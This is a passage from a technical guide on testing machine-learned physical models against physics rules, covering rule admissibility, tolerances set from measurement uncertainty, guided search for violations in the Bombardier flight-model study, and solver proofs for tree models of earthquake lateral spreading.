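A case's distance from the setting where a rule applies is harder to measure than the violation of the rule. For mirror symmetry, Li and colleagues mirror every mesh point and take the largest distance from a mirrored point to its nearest real point. They express this distance, m, in units of a typical gap between neighbouring points and convert it into a score D = m/(m + 1), which is 0 for a perfectly symmetric mesh and approaches 1 as the mismatch grows. For a conservation rule, they compute D from the imbalance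 between inflow and outflow at the boundaries. A score of 0.3 therefore means something different for each rule. Li and colleagues have not calibrated the scores against one another, and the cutoff beyond which a rule no longer applies remains a matter of judgement.

A pass rate can change greatly depending on whether "does not apply" is kept separate from "pass" and "fail". *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models of rivers and their catchments conserve mass, energy and momentum. It applies 37 tests to 32 models, seven of them based on AI. Of the 1,184 combinations, 474 passed, 131 failed and 579 could not be scored, mostly because the model did not output the necessary quantities. For example, a model that predicts only streamflow does not output enough to check whether it loses water. The pass rate is 78 per cent if the unscored combinations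 are left out, 89 per cent if they count as passes and 40 per cent if they count as failures. HydroTuring therefore always reports the number of tests scored next to the share passed.

### Three rules for flow past a cylinder

The main case of Li and colleagues is a MeshGraphNets neural network that models fluid flowing along a channel and around a cylinder. It takes the fluid's velocity at every point of a mesh and predicts the velocities one time step later. Three rules for this model led to three different outcomes.

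Renumbering the mesh points is the software check described earlier. The rule is exact, so its tolerance only needs to cover rounding, and Li and colleagues set it at 10⁻⁶. The measured difference was 0.0, which passes, but the network's design guarantees this result, so it gives no information about the network's accuracy.

The physics is symmetric under mirroring, but the cylinder in the test case sits 7.2 millimetres off the centre line, and some mirrored points land about one gap away from the nearest mesh point, which gives a D of 0.51. Li and colleagues therefore ran the mirror rule only as a stress test, matching each mirrored point to the nearest mesh point, and did not admit the exact rule on this mesh. The model failed at all ten recorded moments of the flow, with a median relative difference of 0.737, about four times the error that the matching itself introduces. Six trained versions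 of the network, tested on three other flows, also failed all 180 tests.

Even this does not settle the matter, because the misplaced points might have had a larger effect on the network than the estimate of the matching error allows for. Li and colleagues resolved the doubt by building a symmetric mesh of a channel without a cylinder, on which every point has an exact partner. The rule was now admissible, and the model failed it with a relative difference of 1.10. All six versions failed on all three inputs. A network that returned zero everywhere for the mirrored input would have scored 1.0, so the two predictions had almost nothing in common. (A tester whose software accepts a new mesh could also mirror the mesh and the cylinder along with the flow, which makes the rule exact wherever the cylinder sits.)

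The model's median one-step error of 2.16 per cent is only 0.0216 on the same scale, but it measures something different from the symmetry test. It covers the whole velocity field one step later, most of which is the current field that the model receives as input. The empty channel is also unlike anything in the training data, so the test proves that the network has not learned exact mirror symmetry but does not show how asymmetric its predictions are for the flows it was trained on. A control run suggested that the violation comes from the learned weights and not from the scaling of the data.

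The fluid is incompressible, so as much must flow out of any small region as flows in. Its *divergence*, the net outflow per unit of volume, should therefore be zero everywhere. This zero-divergence rule is sound physics and meets the first three conditions. However, Li and colleagues found that the divergence was clearly not zero in the solver's data, which the network had been trained to imitate. A tolerance strict enough to show that the model conserves fluid would have failed the solver's data too, so they deferred the rule.

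Instead, they compared the model's divergence with that of the reference data. It stayed within 0.8 per cent of the reference at the moments they first examined, and all 162 time steps passed in a larger run. The threshold was loose, because the model would have failed only if its divergence had exceeded the reference by more than 50 per cent. If the reference data really does lose fluid, a model that copies it faithfully will still pass.

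### The same rules for an airfoil

To check that the screening procedure doesn't give the same answers for every system, Li and colleagues applied the same four conditions to air flowing over an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, at close to the speed of sound. Air is compressible at such speeds, and its density varied across the field by a median factor of 2.25.

| Rule | Cylinder | Airfoil |
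|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the points | Admitted and passed | Admitted and passed, 60 times out of 60 |
| Mirror symmetry | Stress test on the off-centre mesh; admitted on the symmetric mesh, and failed | Rejected, because the air meets the airfoil at an angle |
| Zero divergence | Deferred, because nobody could justify a tolerance | Rejected, because it is false for this flow |
| Conservation of mass with varying density | Equivalent to zero divergence | Deferred |

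The zero-divergence rule failed a different condition in each flow. It was true for the cylinder, but the tester could not measure the divergence well enough to check it. The rule was false for the airfoil because air can expand as it flows. If a kilogram of air expands to 2.25 times its volume as it crosses a region, more volume leaves the region than enters, even though no air has been added, so a model that kept the divergence at zero there would be wrong.

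Under the correct rule for air, the mass in a region changes only by what flows in and out. Measuring this had the same problem as before, so Li and colleagues again only compared the model with the reference data. The model's imbalance was typically 1.19 times that of the reference. They had trained this network on just six flows, and its predictions were poor. This did not affect which rules they admitted, because admission depends on the physics and the measuring method.

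Boundaries, like density, can affect whether a rule applies. In further tests with two simpler equations, Li and colleagues considered the rule that shifting the input sideways shifts the output by the same distance. They accepted it for a domain whose right edge joins its left, because every position there is equivalent. They rejected it for a domain with fixed values at its edges, because a shift moves the pattern closer to one edge, which changes the problem.

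### How many proposed rules survive

Rules drafted by language models need this screening as much as any others. Li and colleagues asked three language models, acting as experts, to propose rules without seeing the four conditions. A panel of models, voting by majority, kept 4 of the 25 proposals as executable tests and 2 as stress tests, rejected 13 and deferred 6 (76 per cent rejected or deferred). The 4 executable tests belonged to families of rules that Li and colleagues were already using. A list of 13 generic rule templates, written without any knowledge of fluids, did about as badly, with 3 admitted.

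The figure should not be taken as a general failure rate. In a second trial, one language model proposed eight rules, and three models from other companies rated seven of them valid by majority vote. The share that survives appears to depend on the prompt and the panel, and no human expert took part in either trial. A deferred rule may also be true, as zero divergence on the cylinder mesh would be among those deferred. The first trial does show that most of the rules in a plausible list from a language model can be unfit to run as written.

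### The numerical floor

Zero divergence was undecidable on the cylinder mesh partly because of simple arithmetic. Take an invented flow whose velocity is u = x² along the channel and v = −2xy across it. Its divergence is ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 2x − 2x = 0, so it conserves fluid exactly. A program that checks this has the velocities only at the mesh points. On a triangle with corners at (x, y), (x + h, y) and (x, y + h), it assumes that the velocity changes at a constant rate from corner to corner, and obtains:

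∂u/∂x ≈ ((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

∂v/∂y ≈ (−2x(y + h) + 2xy) / h = −2x

The sum is h instead of zero. For a flow with zero divergence, the program computes a divergence of 0.1 on a mesh with a spacing of 0.1, and 0.05 on a mesh with half that spacing. The same happens with any smooth, curved velocity field, because over a distance h a curve departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to h². Dividing by h to get a rate of change leaves an error proportional to h.

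Li and colleagues confirmed this on symmetric meshes of nine different sizes, using a flow whose true divergence is zero. On a logarithmic plot of the measured floor against mesh spacing, the slope was 0.984, close to the value of 1 that exact proportionality would give. They also calculated the floor in advance from the curvature of the flow. For a mesh of the size used with the model, they predicted 1.337 and measured 1.343. A tester can use this calculation to check whether a tolerance makes sense before running the model.

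Refining the mesh lowers the floor, but a learned model is usually tied to the kind of mesh it was trained on. Changing the measuring method may be easier. Li and colleagues report that adding up the flow through the faces of each cell allows a definite verdict on conservation. In their tests on the simpler equations, they could set the floor from the small drift in the solver's own totals, and the learned models exceeded it in all 24 cases. The same family of rules thus produced outright failures once the floor was known, so deferring a rule is not a lenient way of testing a model.

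*Data-driven modeling of shock physics by physics-informed MeshGraphNets* (2026) names instabilities and artefacts of the simulation code, as well as discretisation, as reasons why reference data violates its own equations. In its data the mismatch was greatest at the shock front, where the flow changes abruptly, so a single tolerance for the whole field would be too strict there and too lax elsewhere. Its remedy is again to measure the model relative to the reference data.

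Below the floor, a smaller deviation does not mean a better result. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) computes how far predicted airflows deviate from the averaged equations of turbulent flow, and finds that the reference solutions deviate from them too. Applying a learned correction repeatedly reduced the error in one velocity component, measured against the reference solution, from 3.92 to 2.29, but increased the deviation from the discretised equations from 0.11 to 0.62. Larger deviations still tended to go with larger errors, so the deviation helped to rank predictions, but a small deviation did not guarantee that a prediction was accurate.

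### Setting a tolerance from sensor noise

Recorded data contains instrument error, so Ben Braiek and colleagues give the output of each rule a tolerance. If the output must rise when the input changes from x to x̂, the deviation is f(x) − f(x̂), which counts as a violation only if it exceeds the tolerance. The inputs that the rule holds fixed may also vary within the error of their sensors, and this variation may cause a small fall in the output. Engineers at Bombardier set the tolerances from experience and the aircraft's operating specifications.

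When the accuracy of the instruments is known, the tester can calculate a tolerance using the method in JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023). This method carries the uncertainty of each input through the formula to the result.

Suppose the learned model of the heated pipe predicts the outlet temperature from the control settings of the pump and the heater. The tester checks it against the heat balance, using separate meters:

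outlet temperature = inlet temperature + power / (4,180 × flow)

The water warms by 20 °C. The inlet thermometer has a standard uncertainty (the typical size of its error) of 0.1 °C, and the power meter and flow meter have 1 per cent each. An error of 1 per cent in either meter shifts the calculated rise by 0.2 °C. If the three errors are independent, their squares add up:

√(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3 °C

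Even a perfect prediction will therefore typically differ from the balance by about 0.3 °C. The table shows the results for three tolerances, assuming normally distributed errors. The last column is for a faulty model that always predicts 1 °C too high.

| Tolerance | Perfect model: checks that raise a false alarm | Faulty model: checks that miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C | 32% | 1% |
| 0.6 °C | 5% | 9% |
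| 0.9 °C | 0.3% | 37% |

If the tolerance is too tight, engineers waste time on false alarms and may stop reading the reports after a few hundred of them, but loosening it too much lets real errors through. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off for conventional programs, where correct code can break a rule and faulty code can satisfy it by coincidence.

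The choice of tolerance depends partly on the number of checks. Over 10,000 checks, a tolerance of 0.6 °C produces about 460 false alarms for a perfect model, and 0.9 °C produces about 27. The looser tolerance would still expose the faulty model, because 63 per cent of its checks would fail. It would be more likely to miss an error that occurs only in rare conditions, where there are few chances to catch it. More checks do not help with a meter that always reads high, because the error is the same every time.

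This calculation applies only when the model and the rule rely on different readings. If the tester makes up the inputs and uses the same numbers in both, sensor noise does not affect the comparison. The tolerance then has to cover rounding, any approximation in the rule, and whatever scatter from noisy training data the engineers will accept in the model.

### Which mistake to guard against

No tolerance removes both kinds of mistake, so the tester has to decide which is worse. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), addresses this problem for measurements used to decide whether a product meets a specification. Its remedy is a *guard band*, a margin between the limit and the reading at which one acts.

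One of its examples is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is at least 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. This threshold lets some speeding drivers escape so that the police hardly ever fine an innocent one. A tester who wants to report a violation as a defect similarly needs a tolerance well above the noise.

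The same model may need a generous tolerance for its balance rules but a negative one for its safety limits, meaning that predictions must fall inside the limit by some margin. If a pipe's design pressure is 10 bar and the predicted pressure has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 bar, accepting only predictions up to 9.8 bar keeps the chance of approving an excessive pressure at or below 2.3 per cent. Some acceptable designs will be rejected as a result.

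A tester can also check a tolerance by trying it on models known to be right and models known to be wrong. HydroTuring accepts a test only if physically exact models pass it and deliberately broken ones fail. Its main water-balance test allows 5 per cent of the rainfall to go missing. Exact models lose less than one part in a hundred trillion, and a broken model with a hidden leak of 15 per cent fails every time. Of the 22 evaluated models to which this test could be applied, 21 were off by less than 0.2 per cent and the worst by 2.5 per cent, so any tolerance between 2.6 and 15 per cent would have given the same results.

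The choice of 5 per cent is therefore harmless for these models, but it may not be for others. A model that loses 4 per cent of its water would pass. The broken model shows only that the test can detect a leak of 15 per cent, so a tester who cares about smaller leaks needs a broken model with a smaller leak and a tolerance tight enough to catch it.

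## Choosing test inputs and searching for violations

Once a rule has a valid domain and a tolerance, the tester still has to choose which inputs to run. A model with ten inputs has ten billion input combinations even if each input takes only ten values, and the violations may lie in a small region of that input space. There are four main ways to choose test inputs.

| Method | Source of the inputs | Strength | Weakness |
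|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Measured operating points | Every input is physically possible | Rare conditions are missing |
| Random sampling | Random values from the valid domain | Reaches conditions nobody recorded | Many runs find nothing |
| Perturbing recorded points | A record with some of its inputs changed | Starts from a real state | The change may create an impossible state |
| Guided search | New inputs based on the results of earlier runs | Finds more violations per run | The violations cluster, so their number is hard to interpret |

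Recorded data is enough to test a rule about a single output, such as a pressure limit. Testing a directional rule requires two inputs that differ only in the quantity of interest. Recorded data rarely contains such pairs, so the tester usually has to construct at least one input of each pair.

### Random sampling

Random tests can land close together and leave part of the domain untested. To prevent this, *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) divides the domain into regions and gives each region a number of tests in proportion to its size. Suppose a model breaks a rule on 20 per cent of the inputs in one half of the domain and on none in the other half. Two random tests find a violation with a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent, while one test in each half finds it with 20 per cent. The gain is small here, but Zhou and colleagues prove that proportional sampling is never worse than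 random sampling, however the tester draws the regions. In experiments on eight conventional programs with seeded faults, proportional sampling did clearly better than random sampling on six and about the same on two.

Testers restrict the starting inputs so that the changed inputs stay valid. For example, the NOMOS rule for the heated pipe adds up to 5 kW to the power of a heater that can deliver at most 60 kW. If the tester draws starting powers only up to 55 kW, the program never has to discard a pair of inputs for exceeding the heater's limit.

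Drawing every input independently rarely produces cases where most inputs are high or low together. Suppose a power grid has 42 loads of equal size, and the tester draws each one independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. High and low loads cancel out, so the total stays between 75 and 85 per cent of its maximum in more than 99 per cent of draws. The tests would almost never include a cold evening when every town uses a lot of power at once. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by drawing loads with a correlation of 0.75.

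The correlation makes other combinations rare, such as high demand in one town and low demand in the next. In 5,000 test scenarios on a grid with 57 connection points, one of their networks exceeded a generator's limit by at most 0.30 units. A proof covering every combination of loads showed only that the excess would stay below 0.73 units. The difference may come from cases the sampling missed or from a loose bound in the proof.

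### Inputs that depend on each other

A directional rule usually changes one input and holds the others fixed, but in the real system some of the others may have to change too. For example, the air outside an aircraft gets colder as the aircraft climbs. If a tester starts with a flight at sea level on a warm day and changes only the altitude, to 11,000 metres, the test input describes an atmosphere that does not exist on Earth. A strange prediction for that input is not evidence of a defect that could matter in flight.

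*Synthics* (2026) warns that uniform sampling over each input's nominal range can produce physically impossible cases. It cites work in which capturing the dependencies between inputs as constraints sharply reduced the domain to sample. For an aircraft, the tester can write such constraints as a *flight envelope*, the combinations of altitude, airspeed and other conditions in which it can operate. Most machines have an equivalent, such as the range of flows and pressures a pump can deliver.

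Dependence between inputs can also reverse the expected direction of an effect. At a fixed outside temperature, a heated wing is warmer at high altitude because thin air carries away less heat. In a real climb, the outside air also gets colder, which may cool the wing overall. The rule therefore has to specify whether the outside temperature stays fixed or changes with altitude.

Even when the general rule is sound, a particular pair of inputs may not satisfy its conditions. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* gives an example from route planning. If a tester adds a city halfway along one leg of the shortest tour, the rest of the tour should stay the same. But the reference solver rounds distances to whole numbers, which can make a different tour the shortest. The tests therefore check each sampled pair separately.

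The size of the test problems also matters. In the same work, a learned route planner for 20 cities broke a rule about rotating or mirroring the map in 12.7 per cent of tests, compared with 89.5 per cent for the 100-city version. A tester who tried only small problems would have badly underestimated the fault.

### The Bombardier study: models and rules

The study by Ben Braiek and colleagues is an early example of guided search with engineering rules, and it covers the process from the rules to retraining. The team tested two small neural networks they had trained on flight-test data.

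One network predicts the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from 1,338 records of steady flight. The other is the wing-skin model from the previous section, which predicts the temperature at two sensors. It had only 90 records, because recording one can require the pilot to hold the same conditions for tens of minutes. To supplement these records, the engineers derived artificial training points from physics. For example, if the pressure of the hot air is zero, none of it flows, and the skin must be the same temperature as the outside air.

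The rules are directional, and the engineers derived them from the laws of motion and heat transfer:

| Output | Rises when | Physical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Airspeed falls | A slower wing has to deflect the air more to produce the same lift |
| Angle of attack | Weight rises | A heavier aircraft needs more lift |
| Angle of attack | Flaps or slats retract | These surfaces add lift, so the wing needs a larger angle without them |
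| Skin temperature | The hot air's temperature or pressure rises | More heat reaches the skin |
| Skin temperature | Outside temperature rises | The skin loses less heat |
| Skin temperature | Airspeed falls | Slower air carries away less heat |
| Skin temperature | Altitude rises | Thinner air carries away less heat |
| Skin temperature | Angle of attack falls | The air flows over the wing differently |

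The tests combine these changes. For example, a test may make the aircraft both slower and heavier, and the angle of attack must then rise. Since every change in a combination moves the output in the same direction, the engineers do not need to know which effect is larger. Each rule also has a reverse version, in which the opposite changes must make the output fall. Each model also has an invariance rule, which requires that very small changes to the inputs leave the output nearly the same. The separate rules for when the anti-icing system is off omit altitude, airspeed and the hot air's temperature.

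The team limited altitude, airspeed and outside temperature to combinations that occur in service, and lowered the maximum airspeed when the flaps or slats were extended.

These limits do not remove every impossible state. In steady flight, lift must equal weight, and lift depends on air density, the square of the airspeed and the angle of attack. A skin-temperature test may raise the altitude, reduce the airspeed and reduce the angle of attack at the same time, and each change reduces lift. If the air becomes 10 per cent thinner, the aircraft flies 5 per cent slower and the smaller angle reduces lift by another 10 per cent, the remaining lift is 0.9 × 0.95² × 0.9 = 73 per cent. The aircraft would then have to be 27 per cent lighter. Larger changes would require an aircraft lighter than its empty weight. Weight is not an input to the skin-temperature model, and none of the limits that the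 study describes would exclude such states, so some of the model's violations may describe flights that could not happen.

### The search loop

A guided search needs a score that shows how close an input is to breaking a rule. As its score, the study uses the same deviation that it compares with the tolerance. For a recorded flight x and a changed flight x̂, the deviation is f(x) − f(x̂) if the output should rise, f(x̂) − f(x) if it should fall, and |f(x) − f(x̂)| if it should stay the same.

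Suppose the model predicts an angle of 5.0° for a recorded flight and 4.2° for a slower, heavier one. The angle should have risen, so the deviation is 0.8°, which is a violation if the tolerance is 0.3°.

For each recorded flight and each rule, the search works as follows:

1. Set the range for each input. If the rule lowers the airspeed, the range runs from the lowest possible airspeed up to the recorded one. Inputs that the rule does not mention may vary only within their sensor error.
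2. Draw a group of random candidates from these ranges.
3. Run the model on the candidates and calculate their deviations.
4. Save every candidate that lies inside the flight envelope and has a deviation above the tolerance.
5. Use the deviations to generate a new group of candidates, and return to step 3.

The team compared two ways of carrying out step 5. *Particle swarm optimisation* treats each candidate as a particle that moves through the space of inputs. In its standard form, the particle's next step is

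v′ = w·v + a·r₁·(p − x̂) + b·r₂·(g − x̂)

where v is its previous step, p is the best point it has found so far, g is the best point that any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The team tuned the weights to w = 0.8, a = 0.65 and b = 0.75. Each particle thus keeps some of its momentum while drifting towards places where the model did badly.

A *genetic algorithm* instead selects candidates with high deviations as parents, combines the inputs of two parents to make a new candidate, and changes some inputs at random. As a baseline, the team drew the same total number of candidates at random.

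### What the searches found

The table shows results from about 100,000 test cases per search, built around flights that the team kept out of training. The figures are averages over ten splits of the data. Valid inputs are the share of candidates that satisfied the flight constraints. Duplicates are the share of violating inputs that exactly repeated an earlier one, and the violation count excludes them.

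| Model | Search | Distinct violations | Valid inputs | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Random | 340 | 31% | 0% |
| Angle of attack | Particle swarm | 2,828 | 44% | 32% |
| Angle of attack | Genetic | 209 | 28% | 10% |
| Skin temperature | Random | 9 | 90% | 0% |
| Skin temperature | Particle swarm | 400 | 99% | 82% |
| Skin temperature | Genetic | 12 | 82% | 35% |

The swarm found about eight times as many violations as random sampling for the angle of attack, and more than forty times as many for the skin temperature. Ben Braiek and colleagues link this to the swarm's larger share of valid inputs, but for the angle of attack that share was only 1.4 times as large, so most of the advantage must come from concentrating on regions where the model fails. This concentration also produced the duplicates, because the swarm kept returning to places it had already found.

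The genetic algorithm did worse than random sampling on the angle of attack and only slightly better on the skin temperature. These results come from one version of the algorithm on two small models, so they do not show that genetic search is generally poor. Still, a tester should run random sampling as a baseline before relying on a more elaborate search.

The two models also failed in different ways. The angle-of-attack model did well on the invariance rule, and its violations were split almost equally between cases where the angle should have risen and cases where it should have fallen. The skin-temperature model often reacted strongly to tiny changes in its inputs, which the study attributes to the small number of flights. It also violated the rules for falling temperatures more often than those for rising ones. The anti-icing system keeps the skin warm, so the training data contained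 few examples of cold wings.

Two senior Bombardier engineers, one for each system, reviewed the method. They compared it to the "what-if" questions they already ask of a model, such as what happens if one input rises by 1 per cent, but on a much larger scale. Their comments led to two warnings.

Early versions of the method had no tolerance, so they always reported many violations where the output had moved very slightly in the wrong direction.

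The other concern was that the effects described by single-input rules may not simply add together. When several inputs change together, or one changes by a lot, interactions between inputs can noticeably affect the output. More complex systems would therefore need tighter limits on how far a test may move from the recorded flight. This concern also applies to the study's own tests, because their search ranges often extend to the end of an input's possible range.

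### Retraining on the violations

The team then continued training each network on its original data and on the violations found around the training flights. Nobody knew the correct outputs for the changed flights, only the direction in which the output should have moved. They therefore added a penalty to the usual prediction error. For a directional rule it is

penalty = (max(tolerance, deviation) − tolerance)²

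The penalty is zero for any deviation within the tolerance and grows with the square of the excess. A weight λ keeps the penalty at about the same order of magnitude as the prediction error, so that neither one dominates. (The printed pseudocode multiplies λ by the prediction error instead of the penalty. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone who copies the code should correct it.)

The team tested whether the correction carried over to other flights by counting how many of the earlier violations around the held-out flights remained.

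| | Before | After, using random search | After, using particle swarm | After, using genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack: violations removed | – | 81% | 85% | 78% |
| Angle of attack: error | 0.498° | 0.497° | 0.996° | 0.444° |
| Skin temperature: violations removed | – | 100% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Skin temperature: error at sensor A | 4.09 °C | 4.73 °C | 4.42 °C | 3.98 °C |
| Skin temperature: error at sensor B | 7.52 °C | 7.92 °C | 6.83 °C | 7.16 °C |

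The errors are root-mean-square errors on held-out flights. Retraining removed most of the violations in every case, but its effect on accuracy depended on which search had found them. Retraining on the swarm's violations doubled the error in the angle of attack, while retraining on the genetic algorithm's much smaller set reduced it by 11 per cent. The study's conclusion is that the genetic algorithm found few but useful examples. Another possible reason for the difference is that tens of thousands of similar violations made the network fit the measured data less closely.

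The almost perfect results for skin temperature are less impressive than they look. With only 90 flights to start from, the violations were less varied, so correcting some of them probably corrected the rest.

The engineers could still prefer the less accurate angle-of-attack model. They argued that a model with an average error of 1° that follows the rules throughout the flight envelope can be more useful than one with an error of 0.5° that often breaks them. The held-out error is measured on flights like those in the records, but engineers also use the model to explore conditions that nobody has flown. They can allow for a 1° error with a safety margin, but a model that predicts a heavier aircraft needs a smaller angle could lead them to change the design in the wrong direction.

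This argument does not show that the swarm's model was the best choice. Each percentage in the table is a share of the violations found by that method's own search, so the swarm's 85 per cent and the genetic algorithm's 78 per cent refer to different sets. The study does not report how the genetic algorithm's model, which had less than half the error, performed on the swarm's violations. A fair comparison would test all the retrained models on the same set of violations, preferably from a new search. After the engineers asked for more control over the balance, the team added a setting that lets users give the rules more weight.

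### A count of violations is not a failure rate

Different searches found 209, 340 and 2,828 violations in the same angle-of-attack model. The count also depends on the number of test cases, which the tester chooses. When the team increased the swarm search's budget from 40,000 to 100,000 test cases, the count rose from 1,127 to 2,828, in almost exact proportion.

The study treats two violations as duplicates only if all their inputs are identical. Violations on two flights that differ by a gram of weight are counted separately, even if they expose the same error.

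Random sampling comes closer to measuring how often violations occur. About 31,400 of its 100,000 inputs were valid, and 340 of those, or 1.1 per cent, produced a violation. But these inputs were drawn evenly from the search ranges, and aircraft do not fly every combination equally often. To estimate how often a model would fail in service, testers need to draw inputs in the proportions that occur in service.

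A search that finds no violations does not show that the violation rate is zero. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) compared three ways to find violations of directional rules in 90 models, with a limit of about 1,000 tests per model. One, a standard tool that generates random tests, found violations in 42 of the models. Another, which places each new test as far as possible from the earlier ones, found them in 58.

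Their own method found violations in 68 models. It trains a decision tree to imitate the model, uses a logic solver to find a pair of inputs on which the tree violates the rule, and tests that pair on the real model. If the model satisfies the rule, the method adds the model's outputs to the tree's training data and tries again. Two of the 68 models came from software meant to guarantee the rule, and neither of the random methods had found a violation in them. But the random methods found violations in nine models that the solver missed, apparently because the tree imitated those models poorly. Since any of these searches can miss violations, only a proof can rule them out everywhere in a region.

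### Newer search methods

If testers have access to a neural network's weights, they can calculate how the deviation changes with each input and move the inputs in the direction that increases it fastest. This method, called *gradient-guided search*, is common in research on image classifiers, where a tiny change to the image should not change the correct label. *StablePDENet* (2026) points out that in physical models, changing an input generally does change the correct answer. A search that looks only for large changes in the output could therefore report a correct response as a violation.

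One solution is to search for inputs whose predictions break a physical law. *StablePDENet* does this by following the gradient of the physics residual, the amount by which the prediction fails to satisfy the governing equation. Another solution is to calculate the correct answer for every changed input. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) does this by including a numerical solver in the search, which measures the true error but requires a slow solver run at each step. The deviation in the Bombardier study can be calculated without a solver because the rule already gives the expected direction.

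Gradients are often unavailable, for example when a supplier provides only a finished program, but guided search can still work well without them. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to find physically plausible input changes that caused large errors in models of a heat exchanger. Random changes of the same size almost never caused such errors.

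*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, which addresses both duplicate and unrealistic tests for driving systems. The method evolves a group of traffic scenarios alongside a group of changes to apply to them, such as adding fog, after which the car should slow down. It scores each scenario together with changes from the other group, because the same change may cause a violation in one scenario but not in another.

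To avoid returning to the same failure, CoCoMagic keeps an archive of its best test cases, favoring those that add the most variety. It keeps tests realistic by starting from scenarios that occurred in earlier runs of the driving system and lowering the score of any test that strays far from them. The tester can adjust this penalty. In simulation, CoCoMagic found more distinct, severe cases than the baseline searches.

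CoCoMagic was designed for software updates, so its score is the difference in rule violation between the old and new versions of the driving system. This directs the search to behaviour that the update has changed, for better or worse. If both versions violate a rule equally, for example by failing to slow down in fog, the score is zero, so the tester also needs a search that tests the new version alone.

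## Proving that a rule holds for every input in a region

A search can miss violations, but for some kinds of model a *solver* can settle whether any exist. A solver is a program that takes a set of formulas and either finds values that make all of them true or proves that no such values exist. The tester gives it three things:

- the model, written as a formula that links the inputs to the output
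- the region of inputs in which the rule should hold
- the opposite of the rule

The tester gives a solver three constraints that describe the region, the model and the opposite of the rule. The tester uses the opposite because solvers look for a single case, and "the rule holds for every input" means the same as "no input breaks it". Any values that satisfy all three constraints are a counterexample, an input in the region on which the model breaks the rule. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the model obeys the rule everywhere in the region. If the solver runs out of time, the question remains open.

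### A worked example with two trees

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applies this method to earthquake hazard. Lateral spreading occurs when a strong earthquake makes wet soil behave like a liquid and slide towards a *free face*, such as a river bank. Many models that predict it consist of decision trees. Each tree compares the inputs with thresholds and returns a number, and the model adds these numbers to get the *logit*. If the logit is above zero, the predicted probability of spreading is above 50 per cent.

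Kumar explains the method with a model of two trees. Tree 1 looks at the depth of the groundwater and the strength of the shaking, as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity (g):

| Tree 1 | Shaking below 0.42 g | Shaking of 0.42 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater less than 2.5 m deep | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Groundwater 2.5 m deep or more | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Tree 2 returns 0.2 if the free face is less than 1 km away, and −0.3 otherwise.

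The rule is that the model must not predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep. The solver therefore looks for a site with a depth above 5 m and a total above zero. The depth rules out the top row of Tree 1, which leaves four possible totals:

| Total for deep groundwater | Shaking below 0.42 g | Shaking of 0.42 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| Free face less than 1 km away | −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 |
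| Free face 1 km away or more | −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 | 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25 |

Two totals are positive, so the model breaks the rule. One counterexample is a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g.

If the tester restricts the rule to sites at least 1 km from a free face, only the bottom row of the table remains, and both of its totals are negative. These two totals prove the restricted rule for infinitely many sites, because the model's output is constant within each cell. The main model in the study has 100 trees with a total of 2,380 end points. Nobody could list the combinations of end points by hand, but a solver can discard large groups of them at once.

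### The Christchurch study

Kumar trained the models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand, 42 per cent of which had spread. The inputs are groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope and shaking. An earlier model of the same data had reached an accuracy of about 84 per cent, even though in some conditions it predicted less spreading for stronger shaking. The study checks four rules:

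| Rule | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | If the groundwater is more than 5 m deep, the model does not predict spreading | Earlier research found negligible surface effects below 3 to 4 m |
| B | Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk | Soil mechanics |
| C | If the free face is more than 2.5 km away and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model does not predict spreading | No documented spreading in Christchurch that far away or with shaking that weak |
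| D | The same as C, but only for slopes below 0.1 per cent | Flat ground has even less reason to slide |

The study covers tree models built with XGBoost, a widely used program, and *explainable boosting machines* (EBMs), which add up one curve for each input and one term for each pair of inputs. Developers can apply a *monotone constraint* to either kind of model, which forces its output never to fall, or never to rise, as a given input increases.

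| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| XGBoost, constrained on depth, distance and shaking | 69.3% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, constrained on shaking | 70.5% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, constrained on all four inputs | 67.2% | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved |

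The most constrained model satisfies three of the four rules, although D adds nothing because it follows from C. The constraints reduce accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points. This is a large loss, since a model that always answered "no spreading" would be right at about 58 per cent of the sites. None of the 33 variants Kumar trained was both more than 80 per cent accurate and fully compliant. The unconstrained models may be more accurate because of a quirk of this one earthquake or because of a real effect that the four inputs do not capture, and a solver cannot determine which.

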